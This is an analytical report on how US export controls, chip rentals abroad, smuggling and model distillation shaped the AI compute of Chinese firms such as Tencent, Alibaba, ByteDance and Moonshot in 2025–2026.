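Tencent spent 166.1 billion yuan in nine months, more than twice what it spent in all of 2025. In May, analysts still expected it to spend 90 to 100 billion yuan for the whole year, according to UDN's *字節跳動AI投資大加碼 今年資本支出將達9,300億元* (2026).

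James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, had told investors that month to expect much higher spending in the second half because Chinese chipmakers could deliver more "month by month through the year" (The Decoder's *Tencent plans to ramp up AI spending* (2026)). Tencent also rented chips abroad. The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a five-year lease in South-East Asia worth about $7 billion, or about $14,000 per chip a year. This is about $1.60 an hour, less than the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s. Tencent therefore seems to have paid little or no premium for being a restricted buyer, although a discount can be expected for a five-year commitment with about 30 per cent paid in advance.

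Tencent does not separate Chinese from foreign chips in its capex figure, but Nvidia's accounts limit how much could have gone on Nvidia chips. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from all licensed sales of Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. Tencent's capex was $12.2 billion in the quarter to the end of September. Even if Tencent had bought all of those Nvidia chips, they would have made up only a fifth of its capex. The rest went on Chinese chips, memory, servers, buildings and capacity abroad, in proportions that outsiders cannot work out. Huawei was Tencent's largest Chinese supplier, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

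The jump in spending supports Lau's explanation for 2025, because Tencent was buying more chips within two quarters of being able to get them. But it would probably have wanted more in 2026 anyway, because it had launched new AI products that year, including the office assistant WorkBuddy, which had more than 10 million daily users by November. Part of the increase reflects higher prices. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that Lau told investors equipment was expensive and would remain so in 2027. In August he had said that Tencent could resell computing capacity it had ordered a few months earlier at a profit of more than 30 per cent (Yicai's *二季度资本开支翻倍增长* (2026)). This shows how scarce capacity had become, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the US rules in particular, because component costs were rising for buyers everywhere.

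By then money was also getting tighter. In the third quarter Tencent's operations and investments used 69.1 billion yuan more cash than they brought in. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports that there would have been a surplus of 16.9 billion yuan without advance payments for computing capacity, so those payments came to 86 billion. In the nine months to the end of September, Tencent went from net cash of 107.1 billion yuan to net debt of 13.7 billion. It can still borrow, and Mitchell expects the advance payments to decline, but it no longer has a large surplus that it cannot spend.

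### Why training slows and inference does not

In November 2026, after the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, Lau told analysts that Tencent would need longer to train the next version of Hunyuan. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. Mitchell said on the same call that he saw no impact on the cloud business, because it was mainly running inference. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports both statements, which are compatible.

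Slow processors or poor links hold up an entire training run. But inference consists of many separate requests, each of which needs only a small group of chips. A company with slower chips can serve the same number of users by installing more groups, though it spends more on electricity and hardware.

Tencent had also made its models cheaper to run. Mitchell said the models now needed only a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, which produced far more text per second than the company had expected a year earlier. Better software had thus made up for weaker hardware in inference. Lau said computing efficiency was doubling every year in training too, but he still expected a delay.

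Location also matters, because Chinese cloud customers can use Chinese chips at home, while Lau attributed the loss of training capacity to what Chinese companies lease or build abroad. This also limits Mitchell's reassurance, which concerned Tencent's cloud revenue as a whole. In HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* (2026), Lau says Tencent itself can no longer supply high-end GPUs outside China, though it might work with partners there.

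Mitchell had an obvious reason to reassure investors, because shares in Chinese cloud providers had fallen the day before, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. Lau's admission is more credible because it was unwelcome news for the same investors, though he could also have been preparing them for a delay with other causes.

A year earlier, in November 2025, Tencent had enough chips for training but turned away cloud customers because of the shortage. It then bought far more equipment. In the third quarter of 2026 it gave those customers more computing capacity, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (2026), but weeks later it warned of a delay in training. By then Tencent's money could buy enough chips for inference, but it could not make up for the lack of the advanced chips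 the company wanted for training.

### Alibaba's customers come first

Alibaba, the online retailer, earns more than a fifth of its revenue from AI and cloud services, so it can less easily turn customers away. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who was in charge of its Qwen models, said that OpenAI and other American companies devoted a massive amount of compute to research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba was stretched thin: "Just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources." Asked about the chance that any Chinese company would leapfrog the likes of OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years, he put it at 20 per cent or less, according to the Wall Street Journal's report on the conference, carried by Mint.

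The number was an on-the-spot guess about overtaking the leaders, which is much harder than staying close behind them. His description of how Alibaba uses its chips is better evidence, because he saw it every day. When customers take most of the capacity, researchers have less for experiments.

But Lin's account does not by itself show that export rules were to blame. Researchers at a company that bought too few chips would make the same complaint, and Alibaba could also have served fewer customers. Yao, who spoke for Tencent at the same event, was more specific, calling chip-manufacturing capacity the primary bottleneck.

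Alibaba's response to the November 2026 rule is better evidence, because the company's finances had not changed. Its quarterly capital spending had just risen by 60 per cent in a year, to 50.5 billion yuan. The company warned that the rule could affect some of its overseas data-centre plans, CNA reported. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that growth in cloud revenue, then 53 per cent, could slow to between 30 and 45 per cent before recovering by 2028. He also told investors that Alibaba might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, which would reduce its capital spending.

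Wu's warning was gloomier than Mitchell's, perhaps because Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware abroad. Wu did not want to predict the effect on Qwen. He said processors from T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, could already train very large models. He added that Alibaba would have more control over the pace of new models once production increased in 2027 or 2028. Wu has an interest in praising T-Head's chips because Alibaba plans to take the division public, but even he expected to wait a year or more for enough of them.

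### ByteDance's growing budget

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is private, so its figures come from anonymous sources. Its first budget for 2026 was 160 billion yuan ($23 billion), with about half for AI chips, according to Tech Digest's *TikTok parent company targets $23 billion AI spend* (2026). In May, Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that the budget had risen to more than 200 billion yuan, partly because of rising memory prices, with a larger share for Chinese chips.

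Later that month ByteDance was discussing spending as much as $70 billion in 2026 and about $100 billion in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. These numbers were preliminary and subject to revision every quarter. The article's sources put ByteDance's 2025 capex at about $25 billion. That would make the first 2026 budget a small cut, but Tech Digest calls it a significant increase, so the figures probably cover different things.

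ByteDance had the money to buy chips. It earned roughly $50 billion in 2025 and, despite higher AI spending, still made a $20 billion profit in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026). It considered tripling its budget in five months, so it evidently expected to find something to buy. It had agreed to buy millions of Qualcomm chips for its AI services and was planning a $25 billion project in Thailand, a country to which the November rule now restricts chip exports. By December it was moving part of its 2027 Nvidia budget to chips of its own design and to Chinese suppliers.

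### Less money or fewer chips?

Mint reports that UBS analysts put the combined capital spending of China's internet leaders at about $57 billion in 2025, roughly one-tenth of what their American peers spent. The share rises to almost a fifth if the comparison includes only Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, which together invested more than $300 billion.

The gap probably narrowed in 2026. If Tencent and Alibaba kept spending at their third-quarter rates, they would spend about $37 billion and $30 billion for the year. ByteDance would add between $30 billion and $70 billion, depending on which report is right. Together, the three would spend $97 billion to $137 billion, or 13 to 19 per cent of the $725 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend.

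Building a data centre also costs much less in China. Chips made up about half of ByteDance's first budget. If the other half bought twice as much as it would in the United States, the whole budget would buy one and a half times as much. A spending ratio of one-tenth would then be equivalent to about 15 per cent, which still leaves a very large gap.

Capital spending depends partly on access to chips, so the lower spending of Chinese companies does not show that they trail for lack of money or that the export controls matter little. A company may spend less because it cannot afford chips or because it is not allowed to buy them. Either way, it ends the year with fewer chips than an American rival, and its models may be worse as a result.

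Tencent's accounts allow a rough separation of the limits set by money and by chip access. In 2025 it had 182.6 billion yuan of free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending. Adding back the 79.2 billion yuan of capital spending gives about 262 billion yuan, or $37 billion, that it could have invested without borrowing or using its savings. It actually invested about $11 billion, while Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet averaged more than $100 billion each. Tencent's spending was therefore 11 per cent of $100 billion, and could have reached about 37 per cent if it had had free access to chips and invested all of that cash. To close the rest of the gap, it would have needed outside finance or its reserves.

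That is an upper limit on what Tencent could have paid for from its own income, and it had planned to spend far less. Its stated plan of perhaps 98 billion yuan was only about 19 billion more than it actually spent, a tiny difference compared with the gap between its spending and that of the American companies. But export controls were already in force when Tencent made that plan. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article carried by Mint, that the controls had dissuaded many Chinese companies from pursuing the most advanced AI, though it cited nobody for this. Some of the apparent lack of ambition may therefore result from the restrictions, but how much cannot be determined from company accounts.

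The clearest evidence comes from cases where a company's access to chips changed but its wealth stayed about the same. Tencent spent less than planned when chips were hard to get, and much more when supply improved. With companies losing access to Nvidia under the November 2026 rule, three of AsiaOne's sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow. If money were the only limit, these companies would spend the same amount on other suppliers, but AsiaOne's sources said that Chinese factories could not make enough chips to meet demand. One source expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026, although Mitchell had said two weeks earlier that spending would stay near its peak.

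This purchasing evidence shows that chip supply limited what rich Chinese companies bought in 2025, and that by late 2026 Tencent was also nearing the limit of its own cash. It is harder to establish whether more of the best chips would have given Tencent a better model, because the company was also rebuilding its research team.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia offer a comparison with China. Until 2023 they could buy Nvidia's best chips without a US licence, and they could also rent them. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the Abu Dhabi government, trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 A100s in Amazon's cloud and released it in September 2023. The institute ranked its own model among the world's three best language models, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. GPT-4 was clearly better, but Falcon 180B was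 close enough to the frontier for the claim to be plausible.

From October 2023, exporters needed a US licence to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. The next models from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute were much smaller than its Falcon 180B. Falcon 2 had 11 billion weights, and the largest Falcon 3 had 10 billion. In Saudi Arabia, the government's data and AI authority based most versions of its Arabic model, ALLaM, on Meta's Llama 2. Abu Dhabi researchers built K2 Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025, on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

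The licence rule only partly explains this retreat. Gulf companies could still rent chips in American data centres, as the institute had done for Falcon 180B. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, paid the American chipmaker Cerebras to build supercomputers for it in California. The smaller models may be due to Gulf researchers' preferences, or to how few researchers there were, as much as to limits on what they could buy.

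In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. That is 70 per cent of the number Liang thought he would need to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, and Washington has never approved the sale of this generation of chips to China. K2-V2, a model with 70 billion weights that Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released a few weeks later, came too soon to have used them. If Gulf developers have the new chips running for a year or two and still build only modest models, a shortage of researchers or a lack of interest in competing at the frontier would explain this better than a shortage of chips.

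## Moonshot AI and the renting of chips abroad

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B on chips it did not own, and until November 2026 Chinese developers could do much the same. An exporter needed a US licence to sell an advanced chip to a Chinese company, but the company could usually rent the same chip in Malaysia or Thailand without one. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023 that develops the Kimi models, relied heavily on such remote access. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company rents computing power to train its models and prioritises providers outside China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

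### How Moonshot got its chips

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and said that it had narrowed the gap with the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Semafor, citing The Information, reported that the company had combined capacity from several cloud providers while developing the model. The White House said the same month that Moonshot had used Blackwell chips remotely through a facility in Thailand. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that in November Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said his own research showed that Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. Washington has never approved Blackwell chips for sale to China, so these companies must have rented them or obtained them illegally.

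Money did not buy the right to own such chips abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba, both far richer than Moonshot, applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security returned all the applications without acting on them, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Meanwhile, Moonshot was apparently renting newer chips in one of those countries.

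Even with rented chips, Moonshot was probably short of compute. Around the release of K3, it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers so that it could serve existing ones. UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe*, which summarises a CNBC report, describes talks about European clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips. Two people familiar with the talks said Moonshot wanted the chips for inference, and one said it was also interested in using them for training.

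The shortage of compute for inference may have eased by October, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões* (2026) reports that Moonshot charged a third less for this model than for K3. A company that cannot serve more customers has little reason to cut prices, unless the new model needs much less compute.

### What renting costs

A company that rents chips can start work without building a data centre, and it pays for most of the hardware while using it. Tencent's lease from Oracle cost about $70,000 per chip over five years, with little or no sign that Tencent paid a premium for being Chinese, but Moonshot seems to have paid far more.

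In August 2026 Moonshot signed contracts to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300, the strongest Blackwell chip, for 432 million yuan, or about $65 million. The price of 13.5 million yuan per server was roughly 350 per cent above the going rate in the United States, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*, which cites Bloomberg. At the American rate, the same money would have rented about 144 servers. With the usual eight chips in each server, the contracts cost about $250,000 per chip.

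This figure may overstate the premium for renting abroad. It is unclear where the servers are, how long the contracts run and what services they include. If the servers are in China, the price probably includes the cost of getting banned chips into the country.

Moonshot also agreed to pay about 50 per cent of a $150 million contract in Indonesia upfront, or about $75 million, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026), which cites The Information. A typical deposit is 15 per cent, which would have been $22.5 million. Tencent, a much safer credit risk, had agreed to about 30 per cent. The Jakarta Post attributes Moonshot's large deposit to its need for capacity, but the provider may also have wanted protection in case the start-up ran out of money or Washington changed the law.

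Capacity rented from several providers is also less useful for training than one cluster of the same total size, because connections between distant data centres are much slower than those inside one. A developer can use its largest cluster for the final training run and the others for experiments and inference, but that cluster then limits the size of the model.

This problem is less serious for the biggest Chinese renters. ChinaTalk calculates that three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that the research organisation Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. It also finds that rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. Moonshot's difficulty may therefore have come partly from being a small customer that had to take leftover capacity.

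The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Chinese customers had reserved much of the new compute in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand for five to seven years. A long contract protects the tenant from higher prices and competing customers, but offers little protection from the US government. In early November 2026, before the new rule existed, Oracle cancelled its lease to Tencent after American officials expressed concerns. DeepSeek faces less of this risk with the chips it owns in China, because the US government can block new deliveries but cannot easily take back chips that have already arrived.

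### How much of China's compute is rented

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of the year and a third by the end of 2027. It added up four sources: chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity in foreign clouds. It expressed them all in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post article on the study, gives the totals:

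| H100-equivalents | 2026 | End of 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| All other sources | 3.6 million | 6.0 million |
| Total | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Rented share | 22% | 32% |

On these figures, rented chips would provide more than 40 per cent of the compute that China adds by the end of 2027. The institute made this forecast before the US government restricted such rentals, and used it to argue for tighter restrictions.

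The rented part is particularly hard to measure. Cloud providers have had no binding duty to verify who their customers are or to tell the US government, as the think tank CNAS (2026) pointed out. Estimates therefore depend heavily on assumptions. ChinaTalk put the rented share at more than a third in April 2026 and at roughly a fifth in November, after building a new model. The total supply of rentable chips is too large to narrow the range much. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are available to rent commercially, nine times the Institute for Progress's estimate of what China uses.

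Cluster size matters as well as total compute. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a third of the Chinese compute suitable for training the most advanced models, which it defines as clusters of more than 2,000 chips. This comes to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, but the estimates all indicate that renting gave Chinese companies a large amount of compute, much of it of a kind they could not buy at home.

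### The US rule of November 2026

US export law mainly governs the movement of goods, and renting a chip does not move it to the renter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government extend export controls to remote use (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*), but the Senate did not pass it. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November. Its stated purpose is to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

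The bureau restricts rentals by controlling the hardware in the data centre. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the rule. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies to foreign subsidiaries of these companies and to intermediaries that train models for them. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips have arrived, the change of use needs approval.

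The threshold is easier to picture in chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the conversion is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Reuters rounds this to 750 chips. On 750 H100s, DeepSeek's final training run for V3 would take about five months instead of 57 days. A company below the threshold could therefore repeat an impressive run from late 2024, but it would have far too little compute for the largest models of 2026. The clusters of 8,000 Blackwell chips that Moonshot discussed in Europe would have more than ten times the threshold's computing power, even if each chip were only as fast as an H100.

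The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. A Chinese developer can apparently still rent several small, separate clusters without a licence. But sites that share resources or balance their workloads count as linked, so the developer could run separate experiments on these clusters but not combine them for one large training run.

Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain licences. Officials will review applications case by case, but the rule does not list the factors they will consider. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says it is unclear what happens to a data centre that has applied but not received a licence by the deadline.

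The rule also covers countries where the government sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to China. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must report those shipments every month.

The rule also exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an app shows its users. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. The exemption could be very large. DayOne, which runs the two biggest sites in Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance. Operators can often switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model, and officials would find the switch hard to detect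 from outside. Katten also noticed that the rule's introduction contradicts the exemption by giving operators of recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence like everyone else.

Another gap is that the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in the United States, because those chips have not been exported. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this.

Some rentals may have broken the law even before November, although the Carnegie Endowment described the arrangements as perfectly legal in May 2026. Katten reports that, according to the bureau, an existing control required a licence if a Chinese company was the remote user of more than half the capacity. The bureau is encouraging companies that may have broken this rule to report themselves.

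### What happened to Moonshot's plans

Moonshot's next releases should show how much its access to foreign chips was worth. So far there are only forecasts and one abandoned contract.

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expected this six-month interval to stretch to 12 months or longer if it lost all its overseas compute. The source estimated that K4, which would otherwise have been due around January 2027, could slip to mid-2027, and said that capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall. If this is right, Moonshot could not replace the lost compute by spending the same money at home.

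These expectations come from one unnamed person, and the longest delays would occur only if Moonshot lost every foreign provider. The Business Times reports that American labs' measures against distillation have slowed both Moonshot and its rival Z.ai, so a late K4 could have more than one cause. A January release would not show that the rule was harmless, because existing providers can serve Moonshot until 17 February. The model after K4 should be better evidence of the rule's effect, since Moonshot would have to develop most of it under the new rule.

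The abandoned contract is the $150 million one in Indonesia. Moonshot had agreed to rent a cluster of B300s from a South-East Asian neocloud, a company that specialises in renting out AI chips, and planned to start using it as early as 2027. Two people with direct knowledge of the deal told The Information that Moonshot withdrew after the rule came out. Moonshot has not publicly confirmed this.

At the price per chip in Tencent's lease, $150 million would rent about 2,100 chips for five years, which is far above the threshold. The provider would have needed a licence because of its Chinese customer and, if the chips had not yet been shipped, another to bring them into Indonesia. Moonshot could have waited while the provider applied, but it withdrew within days, which suggests that it did not expect approval, or at least not soon enough. It may also have welcomed a reason to leave an expensive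 contract.

Moonshot has since stepped up its search for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Europe is only a partial solution because a provider there needs permission to supply a large cluster to Moonshot, though it can still buy chips for its other customers without the new country licence.

Suppliers and landlords may withdraw capacity before officials refuse any licences. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries, according to the Financial Times. Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* reports that DayOne is ending its contracts with a subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. The US government had just put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist over allegations that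 it diverted chips to China. DayOne's planned share listing is on hold, and it would have to cut all links with Megaspeed to persuade investors to reconsider. Such pressure gives a landlord good reason to avoid Chinese tenants even if the law allows them.

ChinaTalk has modelled the rule's effect on China as a whole. It estimates that for every ten percentage points of rented compute the rule stops, China's compute for frontier training would be a bit more than a month behind schedule by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in its headline would therefore require the rule to stop somewhat more than half of all rentals. ChinaTalk expects a shorter delay in model quality than in compute, because followers can copy from the leaders. It has long called for stricter controls, but it doubts that the government will enforce this one, given that a week after the rule came out, President Trump pressed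 Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang.

### Diverted chips and the price of getting round the rules

Some Chinese buyers have obtained banned chips illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The 90 per cent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000, although courts have not yet ruled on many of them and some of the chips may never have arrived.

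Trade figures also point to substantial chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though errors in trade statistics could explain part of it.

Diverted chips sell at surprisingly moderate prices. Epoch AI finds that they can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one alleged deal, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million. In another, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a premium of only 28 per cent. A third order, for 2,400 chips, was worth $120 million. Buyers paid about $50,000 per chip in all three cases.

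At double the list price, a lab's money buys half as much, which is a serious handicap but much better than being unable to buy anything. Moonshot's August contracts, at four and a half times the American rate, are well above Epoch AI's range. Either the premium rose sharply in 2026 or those contracts covered more than the hardware.

The resale price probably understates what legal access is worth. A buyer of diverted chips takes legal risks and presumably gets no support from Nvidia, so it will pay less than it would for the same chips from an authorised seller. Many of the reported orders are also small. One vendor said companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. A lab that needs tens of thousands of identical chips in one place may not be able to buy them at any price. But larger flows seem to exist. US prosecutors accuse employees of the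 server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware.

Legal alternatives also hold down the resale price of diverted chips. Epoch AI notes that demand for these chips appeared to fall when the US government lifted its ban on the H20 in July 2025. Renting abroad must have had a similar effect, since few companies would pay double for a smuggled chip if they could rent one in Malaysia at close to the normal price. If the November rule does cut off large rentals, diverted chips should become more expensive in 2027, unless Chinese chipmakers can meet the demand.

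## Distillation: learning from models that others paid to train

Chinese developers who rent Nvidia chips abroad can also train their models on the answers that American labs' models give, and so benefit from computing those labs have already paid for. In distillation, as this technique is called, a "student" model learns to imitate a more capable "teacher". Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* points out that this is an ordinary method, which American labs use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute of 2026 is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

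### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pre-training, a model predicts the next token of a text, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more likely. Each correction uses only that one token as the right answer. A teacher model can supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the student model also learns which alternatives were nearly as good and which were absurd.

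A lab that runs the teacher itself can use all these probabilities. An outside customer usually gets only text, but can train the student on the teacher's answers as if people had written them. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the intermediate steps as well as the result.

Much of the saving comes from avoiding trial and error. Labs commonly teach a model to reason through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Many attempts fail, and each yields just one score, however long it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a teacher model gives feedback on every token. A 5,000-token solution therefore provides 5,000 pieces of feedback instead of one.

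Distillation also saves human work. A teacher model can write practice tasks, solve them and grade another model's answers. This could free a lot of expensive time at a lab like DeepSeek, where core researchers label data themselves, as Liang reportedly said.

### A tenfold saving at one stage

Alibaba's Qwen team measured the saving in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). It took a model with 8 billion weights and trained it further in two ways, once with reinforcement learning and once by distillation. It then tested both versions on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students:

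| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 42.8% | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
| After distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute. The team also measured the share of problems that each version solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this share unchanged, while distillation raised it from 90.0 to 93.3 per cent on the 2024 problems and from 83.3 to 86.7 per cent on the 2025 problems. The team took this as a sign that the student had learned to solve problems it could not solve before. But there are only 30 problems a year, so each increase amounts to one extra problem.

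Alibaba owned the teacher, so it could train on the teacher's full output probabilities. A competitor that can only get text from someone else's model would probably save fewer chip-hours. The 1,800 chip-hours do not include training the teacher.

### What the student still has to pay for

The Qwen model had finished its pre-training before the experiment began. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, asked whether a teacher could make pre-training itself cheaper. The researchers, most of them at Apple, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. They divided the cost into three parts:

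total compute = training the student + running the teacher + training the teacher

If a teacher model already existed, distillation produced a better student than ordinary training with the same compute, but only up to a compute threshold that rose with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training did at least as well. If the teacher had to be trained just for one student, ordinary training always produced a better model.

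Distillation therefore saves compute overall only if the teacher has other uses. A commercial model meets this condition because its owner has already trained it for paying customers. A developer that distils one pays for its own training run, and perhaps for each answer, but not for training the teacher. The study used models that were tiny by 2026 standards and measured how well they predicted text, so its exact thresholds may not apply to large reasoning models.

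A tenfold saving in post-training compute also reduces a lab's total compute by less than tenfold. Suppose a lab uses 950 units of compute on pre-training and 50 on distillation. If the ratio in the Qwen experiment holds, it would need 500 units of reinforcement learning to get the same result without a teacher. Its total would be 1,450 units instead of 1,000, so distillation saves 31 per cent. The saving would be larger for a lab that devotes a larger share of its compute to post-training.

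It is also hard to overtake a teacher model by imitating it. Busbridge and colleagues found that students sometimes did better than their teachers, but that too strong a teacher could produce a worse student, because the student could not imitate it well. A teacher's answers are little help with problems the teacher cannot solve. To make progress on those, a follower needs better pre-training or its own reinforcement learning, and both take chips.

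### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Chinese start-up MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. Fortune (2026) placed the accusation in a long debate about how to distinguish fraud from normal industry practice. In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

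In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much higher numbers:

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

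These add up to 190 million, which news reports quote as "nearly 200 million". Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek's share looks small only because Anthropic counted just two weeks of its activity. DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times Moonshot's.

The count for Alibaba grew fivefold between June and September. Either most of the activity happened after the first count ended, or Anthropic later traced more of its traffic to Alibaba.

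The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student model learned. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. It also says Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers the answers as if they came from Kimi. If so, part of what Moonshot gained was inference compute, which it was short of that summer.

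Even 190 million exchanges would be cheap compared with chips. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) lists Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, at $50 per million output tokens. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about $19 million, less than a third of what Moonshot agreed to pay for 32 rented servers in August. Long reasoning could make the actual cost several times higher. But Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so Chinese developers face a second restriction that money alone does not lift.

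### Who says so, and how much it helped

Anthropic says it attributes these campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, but its evidence consists largely of its own account records, which outsiders cannot examine. It also competes with the developers it accuses and has campaigned for tighter export controls. Exame reports that the FBI and two other US agencies named six Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, in an alert two days before Anthropic's September report. The agencies are a second accuser, but they are also American and may have relied partly on what US AI companies told them.

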